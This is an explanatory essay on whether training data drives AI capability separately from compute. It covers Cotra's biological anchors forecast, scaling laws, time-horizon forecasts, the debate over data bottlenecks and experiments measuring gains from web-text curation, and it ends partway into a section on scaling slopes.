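# Training data as a driver of AI capability separate from compute

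## How do compute-based forecasts treat training data?

Training data is what a machine-learning model learns from. For a language model, it is mostly text and computer code, and in the later stages of training it also includes the model's own attempts at tasks. Researchers usually name data as one of three things that make AI systems better, along with computing power, or compute, and algorithms, meaning the designs and training methods that turn data and compute into skill.

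Forecasters of AI progress have mostly built their models around compute. They estimate how much compute it would take to train a very capable system, project how much developers will be able to afford, allow for better algorithms, and use the results to estimate when such a system could be trained. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. Such forecasts seldom include data as a separate variable, but every projection of training compute implies an amount of data, which a reader can calculate with simple formulas.

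Forecasters focus on compute partly because it is easy to measure, whereas "data" and "algorithms" have no standard units, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in a 2022 guide to Cotra's forecast. A weightier reason in the guide is that many of the designs that succeeded in the last decade were already old, and became competitive only when researchers had more compute to run them on. Another is that the compute in use had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012.

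### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a large mathematical function, and training adjusts the numbers in it, called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model goes through a huge body of text and predicts each next token, a unit of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. After each prediction, the training software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

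Researchers measure the compute of a training run by counting arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, and working out the corrections costs roughly twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

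This is bookkeeping. It gives the cost of a run and leaves open how good the resulting model will be. For that, forecasters use a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the most widely used one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the error from having finite data. The capital letters and the exponents are constants that researchers fit to the results.

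The terms are added together, so extra parameters can shrink the second term, which depends on model size, to almost nothing without changing the third, which depends on data. D is the number of training tokens, and a token of spam counts the same as a token of a physics textbook. Any effect of content has to show up in the fitted constants, which hold only for the kind of text the researchers used to fit them.

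In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann used this law to work out how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. They concluded that both should increase at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or D ≈ 20N. Researchers call this the Chinchilla ratio, after the model the team used to test it. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so by this standard it was much too large for its data.

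Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the compute budget determines both the parameter count N and the token count D. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. A forecaster who extends a line from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that 100 times the compute will come with ten times the text, and that the new text will be as useful per token as the old.

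If the developer can't find the new text, it can still spend 10²⁷ FLOP on the original 5.8 trillion tokens by building a model with 29 trillion parameters. The parameter term of the loss shrinks, but the data term stays the same as in the run that used a hundredth of the compute. How close developers are to running out of new text is a separate question.

Many developers train smaller models on far more text than the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter calls for, a practice known as overtraining, because smaller models are cheaper to run afterwards. At a given compute budget, halving the number of parameters doubles the number of training tokens.

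### Cotra's formula

Cotra set out to estimate the year in which an AI project could afford the compute to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The harder half of the problem is the requirement: how many FLOP would such a model take with the methods of 2020? Her main hypotheses answer it with one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

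- F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For reading, that is three or four words. Her central value is about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain.
- P is the number of parameters. She derives it from F, using the ratio between the two in existing neural networks, and centres it on about 3 × 10¹⁴.
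- K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from. This is another scaling law, with data needs rising as a power of the parameter count. In a worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. Roughly, it is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word it is about a second. For a skill whose results show only after months, it could be months.

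The product of the last three factors, H × K × P^α, is the amount of training data in subjective seconds. Multiplying it by F gives the compute. The forecast therefore includes data as a quantity that follows from the size of the model.

In a worked example, she estimates the compute needed to train a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. Assuming a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and at least 3 billion parameters, she arrives at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but the result fits 3 billion.) Training would require about 65 billion data points of an hour each, or more than seven million years of play. By comparison, AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had trained on 400,000 years of play.

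Cotra estimates that this training run would cost $200 million and finds it unsurprising that nobody had paid for it. The estimate covers the computation but not the cost of supplying enough different games for the model to learn how to learn, instead of just getting good at a few of them.

At the scale of a transformative model, the same constants give about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, roughly two per parameter. Cotra divides the possible horizons into short, medium and long, and the middle of her short range is 32 seconds. If each data point were 32 seconds of text, at three or four words a second, the model would have to train on roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ words. That is over a thousand times the 58 trillion tokens in the example above. This is rough arithmetic from central values, while Cotra's own results come from full probability distributions, but it shows the scale of data the formula implies.

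Cotra's rule, in which data grows with parameters to the power of 0.8, requires slightly less data growth than the Chinchilla ratio published two years later. A model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data points under Cotra's rule and ten times the tokens under Chinchilla. The difference compounds over many orders of magnitude, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in H, the effective horizon length.

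Cotra calls the effective horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty, and it is how the kind of training data affects her forecast. Her median estimate of the compute required is about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones and 10³⁸ for long ones. Which estimate applies depends on what the model has to practise. If predicting text builds up most of the useful concepts, a little extra training on longer tasks is enough and the effective horizon stays short. If a substantial share of the data has to consist of long tasks, such as learning a complex new skill over months, those tasks account for most of the compute.

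She also describes a middle case in which a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. Changing this assumption about the mix of training data therefore changes the compute requirement by a factor of more than 100,000, though the result is still presented as an estimate of compute.

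Two of the forecast's six hypotheses need no data term because they count operations directly, one over a human childhood and the other over the whole evolution of nervous systems. Epoch AI lists the weights as 15% for these two combined, 75% for the four that use the data formula, and 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

Cotra estimates how much data a transformative model would need. She then projects the price of compute, the willingness to pay for it and algorithmic progress up to the year 2100, but does not project the supply of data. She writes that, to be as precise as possible, one would have to lower the probability by some amount in case datasets and environments are not available when the computation is, but she does not quantify this correction. An environment here is a setting in which a model can act and get feedback.

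She also makes this assumption when she explains why models had shown so little ability to learn new skills quickly. She attributes this to small models and short horizons, "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck". She pictures long-horizon training as many copies of an agent competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, over episodes that last several subjective years. As an existing example, she offers OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which she describes as very small in scale.

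In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky writes that the biological anchors forecast "acts as if" compute were the only major blocker, and that compute is probably not the only one. He says transformative AI could take much longer, in part because of the difficulty of getting training data and environments for some crucial tasks, which the method essentially does not model. He still finds the forecast useful for setting rough bounds on the date.

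### Effective compute and what it takes in

Cotra's requirement is measured in FLOP at 2020 algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve, so later developers can reach the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If a developer has ten times as many FLOP as in 2020 and each FLOP achieves three times as much, effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

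A related measure, compute-equivalent gain, also expresses a single improvement in terms of compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. Both measures are useful because they put different kinds of improvement on one scale, but this makes it hard to tell afterwards which kinds contributed.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework as an updated version of Cotra's forecast with an added term for AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median date for AGI (artificial general intelligence) from 2053 to 2043. The retrospective compares the yearly growth rates behind both forecasts with more recent measurements for spending, the price of a FLOP, the length of training runs and algorithmic progress. It lists no growth rate for the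 supply of data in either forecast.

The rate for algorithms was by far the least accurate of those rates. Both forecasters put it at about 30% a year, but later measurements put it at about 200%. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives 2030. Changing the efficiency term can move a forecast by more than a decade, so the definition of efficiency matters.

Cotra took her rate mainly from a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They took leading programs from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The collection was the same throughout, so the rate excluded gains from better data. Astral Codex Ten attributes her error to the choice of task, because progress on an easy task had already slowed while progress at the frontier had not. That is probably a large part of the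 explanation, but later measurements on language models may also have included gains from better data.

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models on standard test texts, along with each model's size, amount of training data and publication date. They then fitted the scaling law above, but replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and "effective" data. Each equals the real quantity multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. Effective compute follows from the two by the same rule, C ≈ 6ND. If a 2021 model needed fewer tokens than a 2016 model to reach the same loss, the difference appears in the fit as an effect of the calendar year.

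A newer model may need fewer tokens because it learns more from the same text or because its developers removed low-quality text. The model's date doesn't show which, and the paper lists this as a limitation of its method. Its measured savings in compute therefore include both better data and better use of data. The introduction counts textbook-quality examples and dataset pruning among the sources of algorithmic progress. Gains from data quality are thus part of the efficiency term, and estimating their share requires other evidence.

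The fitted model treats the quantity of data, D, as a separate input, and the paper estimates its contribution. Between an early transformer of 2018 (the transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models) and GPT-3, the paper attributes about 57% of the improvement to more parameters, 36% to more data, and the small remainder to efficiency. Its summary combines parameters and data as "compute scaling", which is fair accounting because compute, C, includes D. But readers who see only the headline, that compute scaling explains 60 to 95% of the gains, won't learn that a good part of that scaling was extra text.

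### Forecasts of time horizons

More recent forecasts often target a measured ability instead of a brain-sized model. The usual measure is the time horizon defined by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team, which publishes AI timelines, guesses that AI systems will begin to improve themselves in earnest at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. Such a threshold specifies what a model must be able to do, but not which data would get it there.

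Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, have the sparest model of the group. Its first equation is

Y = F(AC)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for algorithms, so that AC is effective compute. F stands for whatever function connects the two. A second equation makes the growth of A depend on its present level and on the compute that developers spend on experiments. Horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this the authors derive that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. Under OpenAI's own projections of its spending, agents would manage month-long tasks half the time in 2033, where the simple trend gives 2029.

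Neither equation has a term for data, but data does come up in the test of the idea. If the idea is right, models that share the same algorithms and differ only in compute should fall on a straight line when the logarithm of time horizon is plotted against the logarithm of compute. The test uses two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, partly because data quality changes very little within each family.

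The points lie close to a line but flatten towards the top. The authors suggest this may be because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on the same body of text. The smallest model is therefore heavily overtrained compared with the largest, and each FLOP used to train it reduced the loss by less. To correct for this, the authors used the Chinchilla loss formula to replace each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised the share of variation explained by a single common slope from 0.906 to 0.949.

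That correction shows that the whole forecast depends on data and parameters staying in roughly the same proportion, the condition under which compute predicts the time horizon well. According to the paper, developers of the models in METR's sample probably did keep the proportion closer to constant. The projection to 2033 relies on the same condition, so it allows for a slowdown in compute growth but cannot represent a slowdown in data growth alone.

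Whitfill and colleagues also count better data as algorithmic progress, even more completely than Ho and colleagues do. They estimate algorithmic progress, A, by working out how much effective compute would account for the growth in time horizons, then subtracting the growth in actual compute. The remainder is about 3.5 times per year. It includes everything developers did after pretraining, so A includes both a cleaner corpus and new reinforcement learning tasks.

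In the second equation, A grows through experiments alone (an appendix adds researchers' labour, with little effect on the result). This implies that better data is a by-product of running experiments, and that nobody has to buy or commission it. That may be close to true for filtering a web crawl, where much of the work is testing which filter produces the better model. It is less plausible for tasks that a specialist has to write and check by hand, or for kinds of work that have left no written record to filter.

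## What exactly is the objection, and who has made it?

Around the end of 2021, commenters on an essay by Karnofsky discussed at length Cotra's one-sentence allowance for missing datasets and environments. The essay was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, who had criticised the biological anchors forecast on other grounds. One commenter, greghb, wrote that the sentence about data seemed to him the weakest part of the forecast.

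greghb thought forecasters had to take seriously the possibility that data was a much bigger bottleneck than compute. People happened to have written an enormous amount of text for GPT-3 to predict, so developers had an obvious use for extra compute. If that approach stopped working, they would be stuck. To predict when AGI would arrive, forecasters would then have to estimate which datasets and environments it requires, and greghb wasn't sure anyone knew what those looked like. He offered the complete history of the Earth since life emerged as an upper bound.

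Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed. He wrote that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion on 2,000 professionals, at $100,000 a year each for five years, to build environments and collect data. This would have to work for only one transformative or dangerous task. He also argued that humans need little data to become generally intelligent, so a machine might not need much either. He cited the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that methods relying on more compute have consistently beaten attempts to build in human knowledge. Finally, he thought Cotra had already covered the risk. She set aside 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low, and he read about half of that as an allowance for data. Anyone who thought this allowance was too low could raise the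 figure in her spreadsheet.

greghb responded to the point about buying data by saying that the familiar examples, such as parallel texts for translation, are familiar because they were easy to make. He said that data for a transformative task has to contain the structure the task requires, and that researchers had put little effort into checking whether their datasets did. For example, some training text includes physics textbooks with the answers to the exercises at the back, so a model that could do the exercises would predict those pages better. He doubted that GPT-3 was learning any physics this way and thought researchers lacked a good test for it.

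He also did not accept the comparison with people, because evolution has already shaped an infant's brain, and the transformers in Cotra's forecast can do far less with a lifetime of experience. He suspected that "only one task" was less of a concession than it sounded, because hard tasks may contain each other. For example, a system that can answer any question can also translate, since someone can ask it how to say a passage in French. If transformative tasks overlap like this, there may be no easy one to start with.

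Kokotajlo agreed that the framework should model data requirements explicitly, but he still didn't think the problem was hard. He wrote that people knew only that it had been too hard for the effort spent on it so far.

Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of these points. He didn't expect a newly initialised network to learn as efficiently as a person. He added that if there were five or more separate tasks whose automation would transform the world, someone would have to explain why transformative events have been so rare in history. He called the point about data "one of the most compelling objections to Bio Anchors" and said it was stronger than the ones Yudkowsky had focused on.

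He was still sympathetic to the forecast's numbers. Compute remained an important bottleneck, and if data became the bottleneck instead, he expected developers to shift their efforts to data and have several decades to succeed. The internet would keep growing, and AI systems could help find and clean its contents. Companies could monitor researchers and contractors at work, or design products to collect data. Automating science and engineering might be enough for transformative AI, and he thought these fields were especially suited to learning from digital records. He also guessed that developers could make AIs compete with each other, because most of the challenge in the human environment comes from competition between people.

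Most of these are reasons to expect that the data will turn up eventually. They reasonably defend a forecast centred on the 2050s, like Cotra's. They support a date of 2030, as in the updated version of Davidson's model, less well, because a five- or ten-year delay in getting the right data would then be the largest error in the forecast. Competition between AIs is different because it would replace data collection with computation. Karnofsky expected it to take a lot of compute, and if it worked, a forecast based on compute would need little correction.

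### Quantity, quality and coverage

The exchange is easier to follow with three meanings of "more data" kept apart:

- Quantity is more data of a kind the developer already has. A developer that has trained on web pages up to 2024 adds the pages from 2025.
- Quality is better examples of skills the data already shows. The developer replaces forum posts containing faulty algebra with correct worked solutions.
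- Coverage is data on skills that have been missing. The developer obtains a full record of an engineer tracing a fault through a large program for two days, including the dead ends, which people rarely write down.

The D in a scaling law measures only the quantity of data, so Kokotajlo's 2,000 professionals would hardly affect it. If each wrote 500 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year, they would produce ten billion words in five years, or roughly 0.2% of the 5.8 trillion tokens that the Chinchilla ratio implies at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company would hire them for the quality or coverage of their writing, and a forecast that counts tokens would miss nearly everything the company paid for.

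Coverage was greghb's main concern, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. Another participant in the exchange suggested listing the tasks a typical person can do, identifying the experiences people need to learn each one, and checking whether AI systems have trained on those experiences. Poor coverage does have a visible effect. In slides for a talk, the computational linguist Anna Rogers (2026) asks why models consistently do worse on material unlike their training data if more compute is the solution.

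### Three separate claims

"Data matters as well as compute" can mean at least three things, and critics often move between them without notice.

One claim is that capability varies with data at fixed compute. Researchers could test this by training models on different data with the same number of FLOP and comparing them on the same tasks. The ordinary scaling law already implies a weak version, because moving compute from parameters to tokens changes the loss. The stronger version is that two models with the same number of parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, will perform differently if one model's tokens are better or cover more. This claim is about experiments and implies nothing about what has happened in the industry.

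Another claim is that some of the past gains credited to algorithms came from data. To test this, researchers would have to separate the two, for instance by training with old methods on new data and with new methods on old data, and then estimate how much each contributed. The claim can be true only if data has an effect at fixed compute, but data could have that effect without having contributed to past gains. If developers had used text of much the same quality for ten years, better text would explain none of their progress, even if it made a large difference in experiments.

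The remaining claim is that data may not grow in step with compute, so a trend that holds while they grow together could break. Supporting this claim requires growth rates for compute and for the kind of data that matters, and some evidence that developers can't substitute one for the other. The trend could break downward. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out around 2029, at about the time when funding can no longer sustain the present growth in compute unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. The trend could also break upward if developers open up a rich source of data that they had not used before.

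The supply claim doesn't depend on the historical one. Data could run short next year even if it contributed nothing to measured algorithmic progress, and it could explain half of that progress without ever becoming scarce if developers can always improve it by using compute to filter it. But a shortage affects capability only if capability depends on the data that runs short.

greghb's claim was about whether the supply of data would provide enough coverage, and he expected any break in the trend to be downward. Kokotajlo and Karnofsky responded to his point about supply, but neither argued that the content of the data makes no difference.

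### Two meanings of "independent"

The word "independent" causes similar confusion. Suppose that over some range a model's score Y on a set of tests rises with the logarithm of compute, C, and of useful data, Q:

Y = a log C + b log Q

Data has a separate effect on capability if b is greater than zero, meaning that more useful data raises the score while compute stays the same. It is a separate cause of growth if, in addition, Q can rise or stall over the years for reasons that don't also determine C.

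An input can have a separate effect without being a separate cause of growth. The number of parameters is an everyday case: it has its own term in the scaling law, but under the Chinchilla ratio it follows from the compute budget, so nobody needs to forecast it separately. Data would be in the same position if Q always grew as a fixed power of compute, C^k. The formula would then reduce to

Y = (a + bk) log C

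and a forecaster who tracked compute alone would predict the score correctly, while giving compute the credit for both.

With base-10 logarithms, a and b equal to 1, and k equal to ½ (its value under the Chinchilla ratio), every tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 points, including 0.5 from data. If the link then breaks because the supply of useful data stops growing, the next tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 point. If it breaks because a new source lets data grow tenfold as well, the next increase adds 2. Results before the break would be the same in both cases, so a good fit to past compute can't rule out either one.

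Such a forecast can work even if compute doesn't cause the growth in data, because the same budget might pay for both. In Kokotajlo's example, a company spends a tenth as much on data as on chips. The forecast holds as long as developers keep getting about as much useful data per dollar as before. But greghb rejected that assumption because he thought developers had so far bought only the data that was easy to make.

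### Later versions of the objection

Critics since then have mostly argued that training data affects capability when compute is held fixed. Several have also drawn conclusions about past AI progress or the supply of data that need more evidence.

A US executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP above which models had to meet extra reporting requirements, and the EU AI Act set one at 10²⁵. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that such thresholds are a poor guide to risk, partly because models trained on better data don't need as much compute. She supports this fixed-compute claim with the right kind of evidence, a large body of work in which researchers removed duplicates from training text, pruned it or gave priority to the most useful examples, and found that this could make up for a smaller model. If a developer can shrink a dataset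 without hurting performance, the training run also takes fewer FLOP.

Her best-known examples are less direct. Aya 23 (8 billion parameters) easily outperforms the older BLOOM (176 billion), and Llama 3 (8 billion) outperforms Falcon (180 billion). These models differ in design and training method as well as data, and parameter count does not measure training compute. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as many tokens as a 176-billion-parameter model uses about the same training compute (C ≈ 6ND). Hooker also attributes much of the recent growth in risk to optimisation strategies and high-quality data rather than to FLOP alone. That is a historical claim, but she does not say how much each of the two contributed.

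James Betker put the case for data in its most extreme form after almost a year of training models at OpenAI. He noticed that nearly every model trained on the same dataset with "enough weights and training time" converges to the same point. He concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour and that everything else is a means of delivering compute efficiently. But his condition already includes a great deal of compute. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, also treats a pretrained model as an approximation of its data, but adds that how close the approximation is depends on the model's capacity. Even if Betker is right about where models converge, a forecaster still has to estimate how much compute it takes to get there and when a developer can afford it.

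Jack Morris turned the idea into a history of the field. In a 2025 essay, *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, which Freethink reprinted, he names four breakthroughs and matches each to a source of data that developers were using at scale for the first time:

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks, from 2012 | ImageNet's labelled pictures |
| Transformers and language models, from 2017 | Text from the web |
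| Learning from human feedback, 2022 | People's judgements of which text is good |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer |

The underlying methods were much older. Morris traces the training objective for language models to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning behind the two most recent breakthroughs to methods from 1992. He also describes researchers who spent about a year making hundreds of changes to a language model that wasn't a transformer, and ended up with one that performed about as well as a transformer on the same data. He infers from this that there is an upper limit to what any model can learn from a given dataset.

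The inference is weak because two designs can tie without either having reached a limit. The history is more persuasive, but Morris compares data with new ideas, and compute rose throughout the same period. Hooker credits graphics chips with the takeoff of deep networks because they made training practical. Morris expects Google to train on YouTube's video once models are efficient enough or computers powerful enough. If so, the video already exists and developers are waiting for compute, as a compute-based forecast assumes. Morris makes a good case that new data sources change what models can do, but a weaker case that their arrival is a separate cause of growth.

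Will Depue makes the stronger claim about data supply in *A Stargate for Data*. He argues that developers' models have resembled each other because every developer can buy the same chips and, until now, all have trained on much the same internet. He expects the models to diverge as developers collect their own data, and he credits targeted data collection and custom reinforcement learning tasks and environments with much of the past year's visible progress. If he is right, two developers with equal compute could progress at different speeds. This is his judgement about the industry, and he gives no measurement that separates the effect of data from that of compute.

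Other critics question the bitter lesson that Kokotajlo relied on. Rogers argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, on the ICLR Blogposts site, that Sutton's lesson leaves out training data, and that good training data for a language model has to come from people. Sutton has since called it an interesting question whether language models fit his lesson, because they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". This weakens the lesson as a reason to ignore data. If the most successful compute-intensive method of the period also depended on a huge stock of human writing, its success doesn't show that compute was the only scarce input.

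Kushal Chakrabarti applied the argument to supply in *The Bitter Lesson Is Misunderstood* (2025). He points out that doubling the number of chips requires about 1.41 times as many training tokens, and that developers have already used nearly the whole internet. "There is no second Internet," he writes. He sees two ways forward. New kinds of data might bring very large gains or none, while he expects better model designs to bring steady gains of 20 to 30%.

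One reader complained that this was obvious, because scaling laws already include the amount of data. They do, but Chakrabarti explained in the same discussion that he meant the kind of data that would get models past a specific obstacle, rather than more data in general. The obstacle at the time was tasks that take a person four to eight hours. He thought that if developers could check success automatically in some area of work, they could produce practically unlimited data for it, and that the problem was to find the areas where this is possible.

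Other readers disagreed about how widely such checking could be used. One cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, as proof that compute can generate its own training data. Another replied that chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and asked what the equivalent would be for language. The answer was that the method already worked well for mathematics and algorithms, where it had helped models reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that results in fields such as theoretical physics were much harder to check. If that is right, how readily compute can be turned into training data depends on the field.

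## How much capability does better-selected text add at the same compute?

Critics' most easily tested claim about data is that capability varies with data at fixed compute. Several teams have tested it with text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages dating back to 2007. They found large gains from curation, which means selecting, filtering, deduplicating and mixing existing text. The gains vary with the test and the size of the training run.

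### From a web crawl to a training set

Training on a token from a cookie notice takes as much compute as training on one from a textbook. A small model also has limited capacity in its parameters, and whatever it uses to predict spam is unavailable for anything else. Curation tries to save both compute and capacity. Two public projects documented the process and tested it step by step. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) released 240 trillion tokens of raw web text for other researchers to filter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reduced 96 Common Crawl snapshots to 15 trillion tokens.

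**Extraction.** Common Crawl provides each web page as code and as plain text, but the plain text is full of menus and boilerplate. A model trained on it uses some of its compute to learn to predict navigation bars. When Li and colleagues extracted the text from the code themselves with better software, the average score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 22 tests rose from 20.7 to about 24, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

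**Deduplication.** A second copy of a page teaches a model little, and the model may use its parameters to memorise it. The usual method, MinHash, computes a compact fingerprint from each page's five-word sequences and drops pages that are at least about 75% alike. Removing too much can make the training text worse. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, which deleted up to 90% of the oldest ones. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% that survived was worse training text than the 90% removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online for years and so appear in many snapshots. Deduplicating each snapshot separately gave better results.

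**Rules.** The next filters drop pages based on features that a program can check, such as language, repeated lines and punctuation. One FineWeb rule removes any page where 12% or fewer of the lines end in a punctuation mark. These pages are mostly lists and fragments, and a model trained on them learns little about connected prose. Together, three such rules removed 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

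Rule-based filters remove text that doesn't look like prose, but much of what remains is fluent and uninformative, so some teams also use a classifier. Li and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on about 400,000 documents and kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages. Half of the training documents were random web pages, and half were examples of useful text, made up of written instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. When they used Wikipedia as the example of useful text instead, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 41.0 to 35.7. Penedo's team had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a model that needs much less compute to imitate the ratings, and kept every page that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, which they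 named FineWeb-Edu.

**Mixing.** Developers often add books, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia to supply what web pages lack. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with such sources, the score rose by 2.2 points when the web text was C4, an older and more loosely filtered collection, but fell by 1.2 points when it was their own DCLM-Baseline.

### Same compute, different text

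To measure what the text contributes, Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data. For each version of the dataset, they trained two models on different random samples and averaged the scores. Li and colleagues fixed the training recipe at each of five compute scales, from 2 × 10¹⁹ to about 10²² FLOP, and varied only the dataset.

A year later, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, in which they trained more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. They ranked web pages by similarity to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, rather than by their own idea of good text, and held back the test questions.

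In the table, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, ARC is a set of school science questions, and Matrix is another public web corpus. The teams ran MMLU differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Source | Model and tokens | Change of text | Result | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | 1.71B parameters, 350B tokens | FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu | MMLU 33% to 37%, ARC 46% to 57% | Not reported |
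| Penedo and colleagues | 1.71B parameters, 300B and 38B tokens | Matrix to FineWeb-Edu | Similar MMLU score, about 33.6% | About 8 |
| Li and colleagues | 7B parameters, 280B tokens | FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline | MMLU 37.3% to 50.8% | More than 2 |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Many sizes, 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP | Cleaned web text to benchmark-matched text | Same average on ten tests | 4.7 |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | 7B parameters, 1.4T tokens | Cleaned web text to benchmark-matched text | Average of ten tests 63.3% to 66.5% | Not reported |

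Only the 4.7 figure was published as a compute-equivalent gain. The 8 is a ratio of tokens, which equals the ratio of compute when model size is fixed. The "more than 2" follows from another run by Li's team, in which training on DCLM-Baseline for 140 billion tokens gave a higher MMLU score than training on FineWeb-Edu for 280 billion.

These effects are big, and they understate the value of a whole pipeline, because the "cleaned web text" in Mizrahi's comparison had already gone through extraction, rule-based filters and some deduplication. The 4.7 is the gain from the last selection step alone. Li and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline beats Meta's Llama 2 of the same size by 5 points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute. That result is more dramatic, but Meta trained Llama 2 with its own recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the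 text.

The gain varies a lot from one test to another. In Mizrahi's study it ranges from 10.4 on the easier ARC questions to 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In the 7-billion-parameter runs on 1.4 trillion tokens, DCLM-Baseline adds 8.5 points on MMLU and nothing on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. Selecting pages that explain things helps with exams, but it helps less with everyday situations because the web already had plenty of text about them.

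Some of the gain on the chosen tests is offset by losses in other abilities. When Mizrahi and colleagues scored their models on 39 other benchmarks, the models trained on text matched to the original ten got 44.2, below DCLM-Baseline at 46.3. They describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. When they instead matched the text to the 39 and tested on the original ten, their models scored about the same as DCLM-Baseline in the longest runs (65.0 against 64.8). So it's fair to credit selection with a broad improvement over unselected text, but the 4.7 figure partly reflects how well the selection fits the test.

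Mizrahi's team holds that data quality is meaningful only relative to a task. Results with FineWeb-Edu support this. Models trained on it predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than models trained on ordinary FineWeb, but predicted Reddit and other broad web text worse.

### Does selection change the slope?

The data term in the scaling law is B/D^b, where D is the amount of training data. If better selection lowers B, the gain is equivalent to multiplying the data by the same factor at every scale. If it raises the exponent b, the gain grows as data increases. The difference matters to forecasters because the first is a one-off gain, while the second changes the trend.

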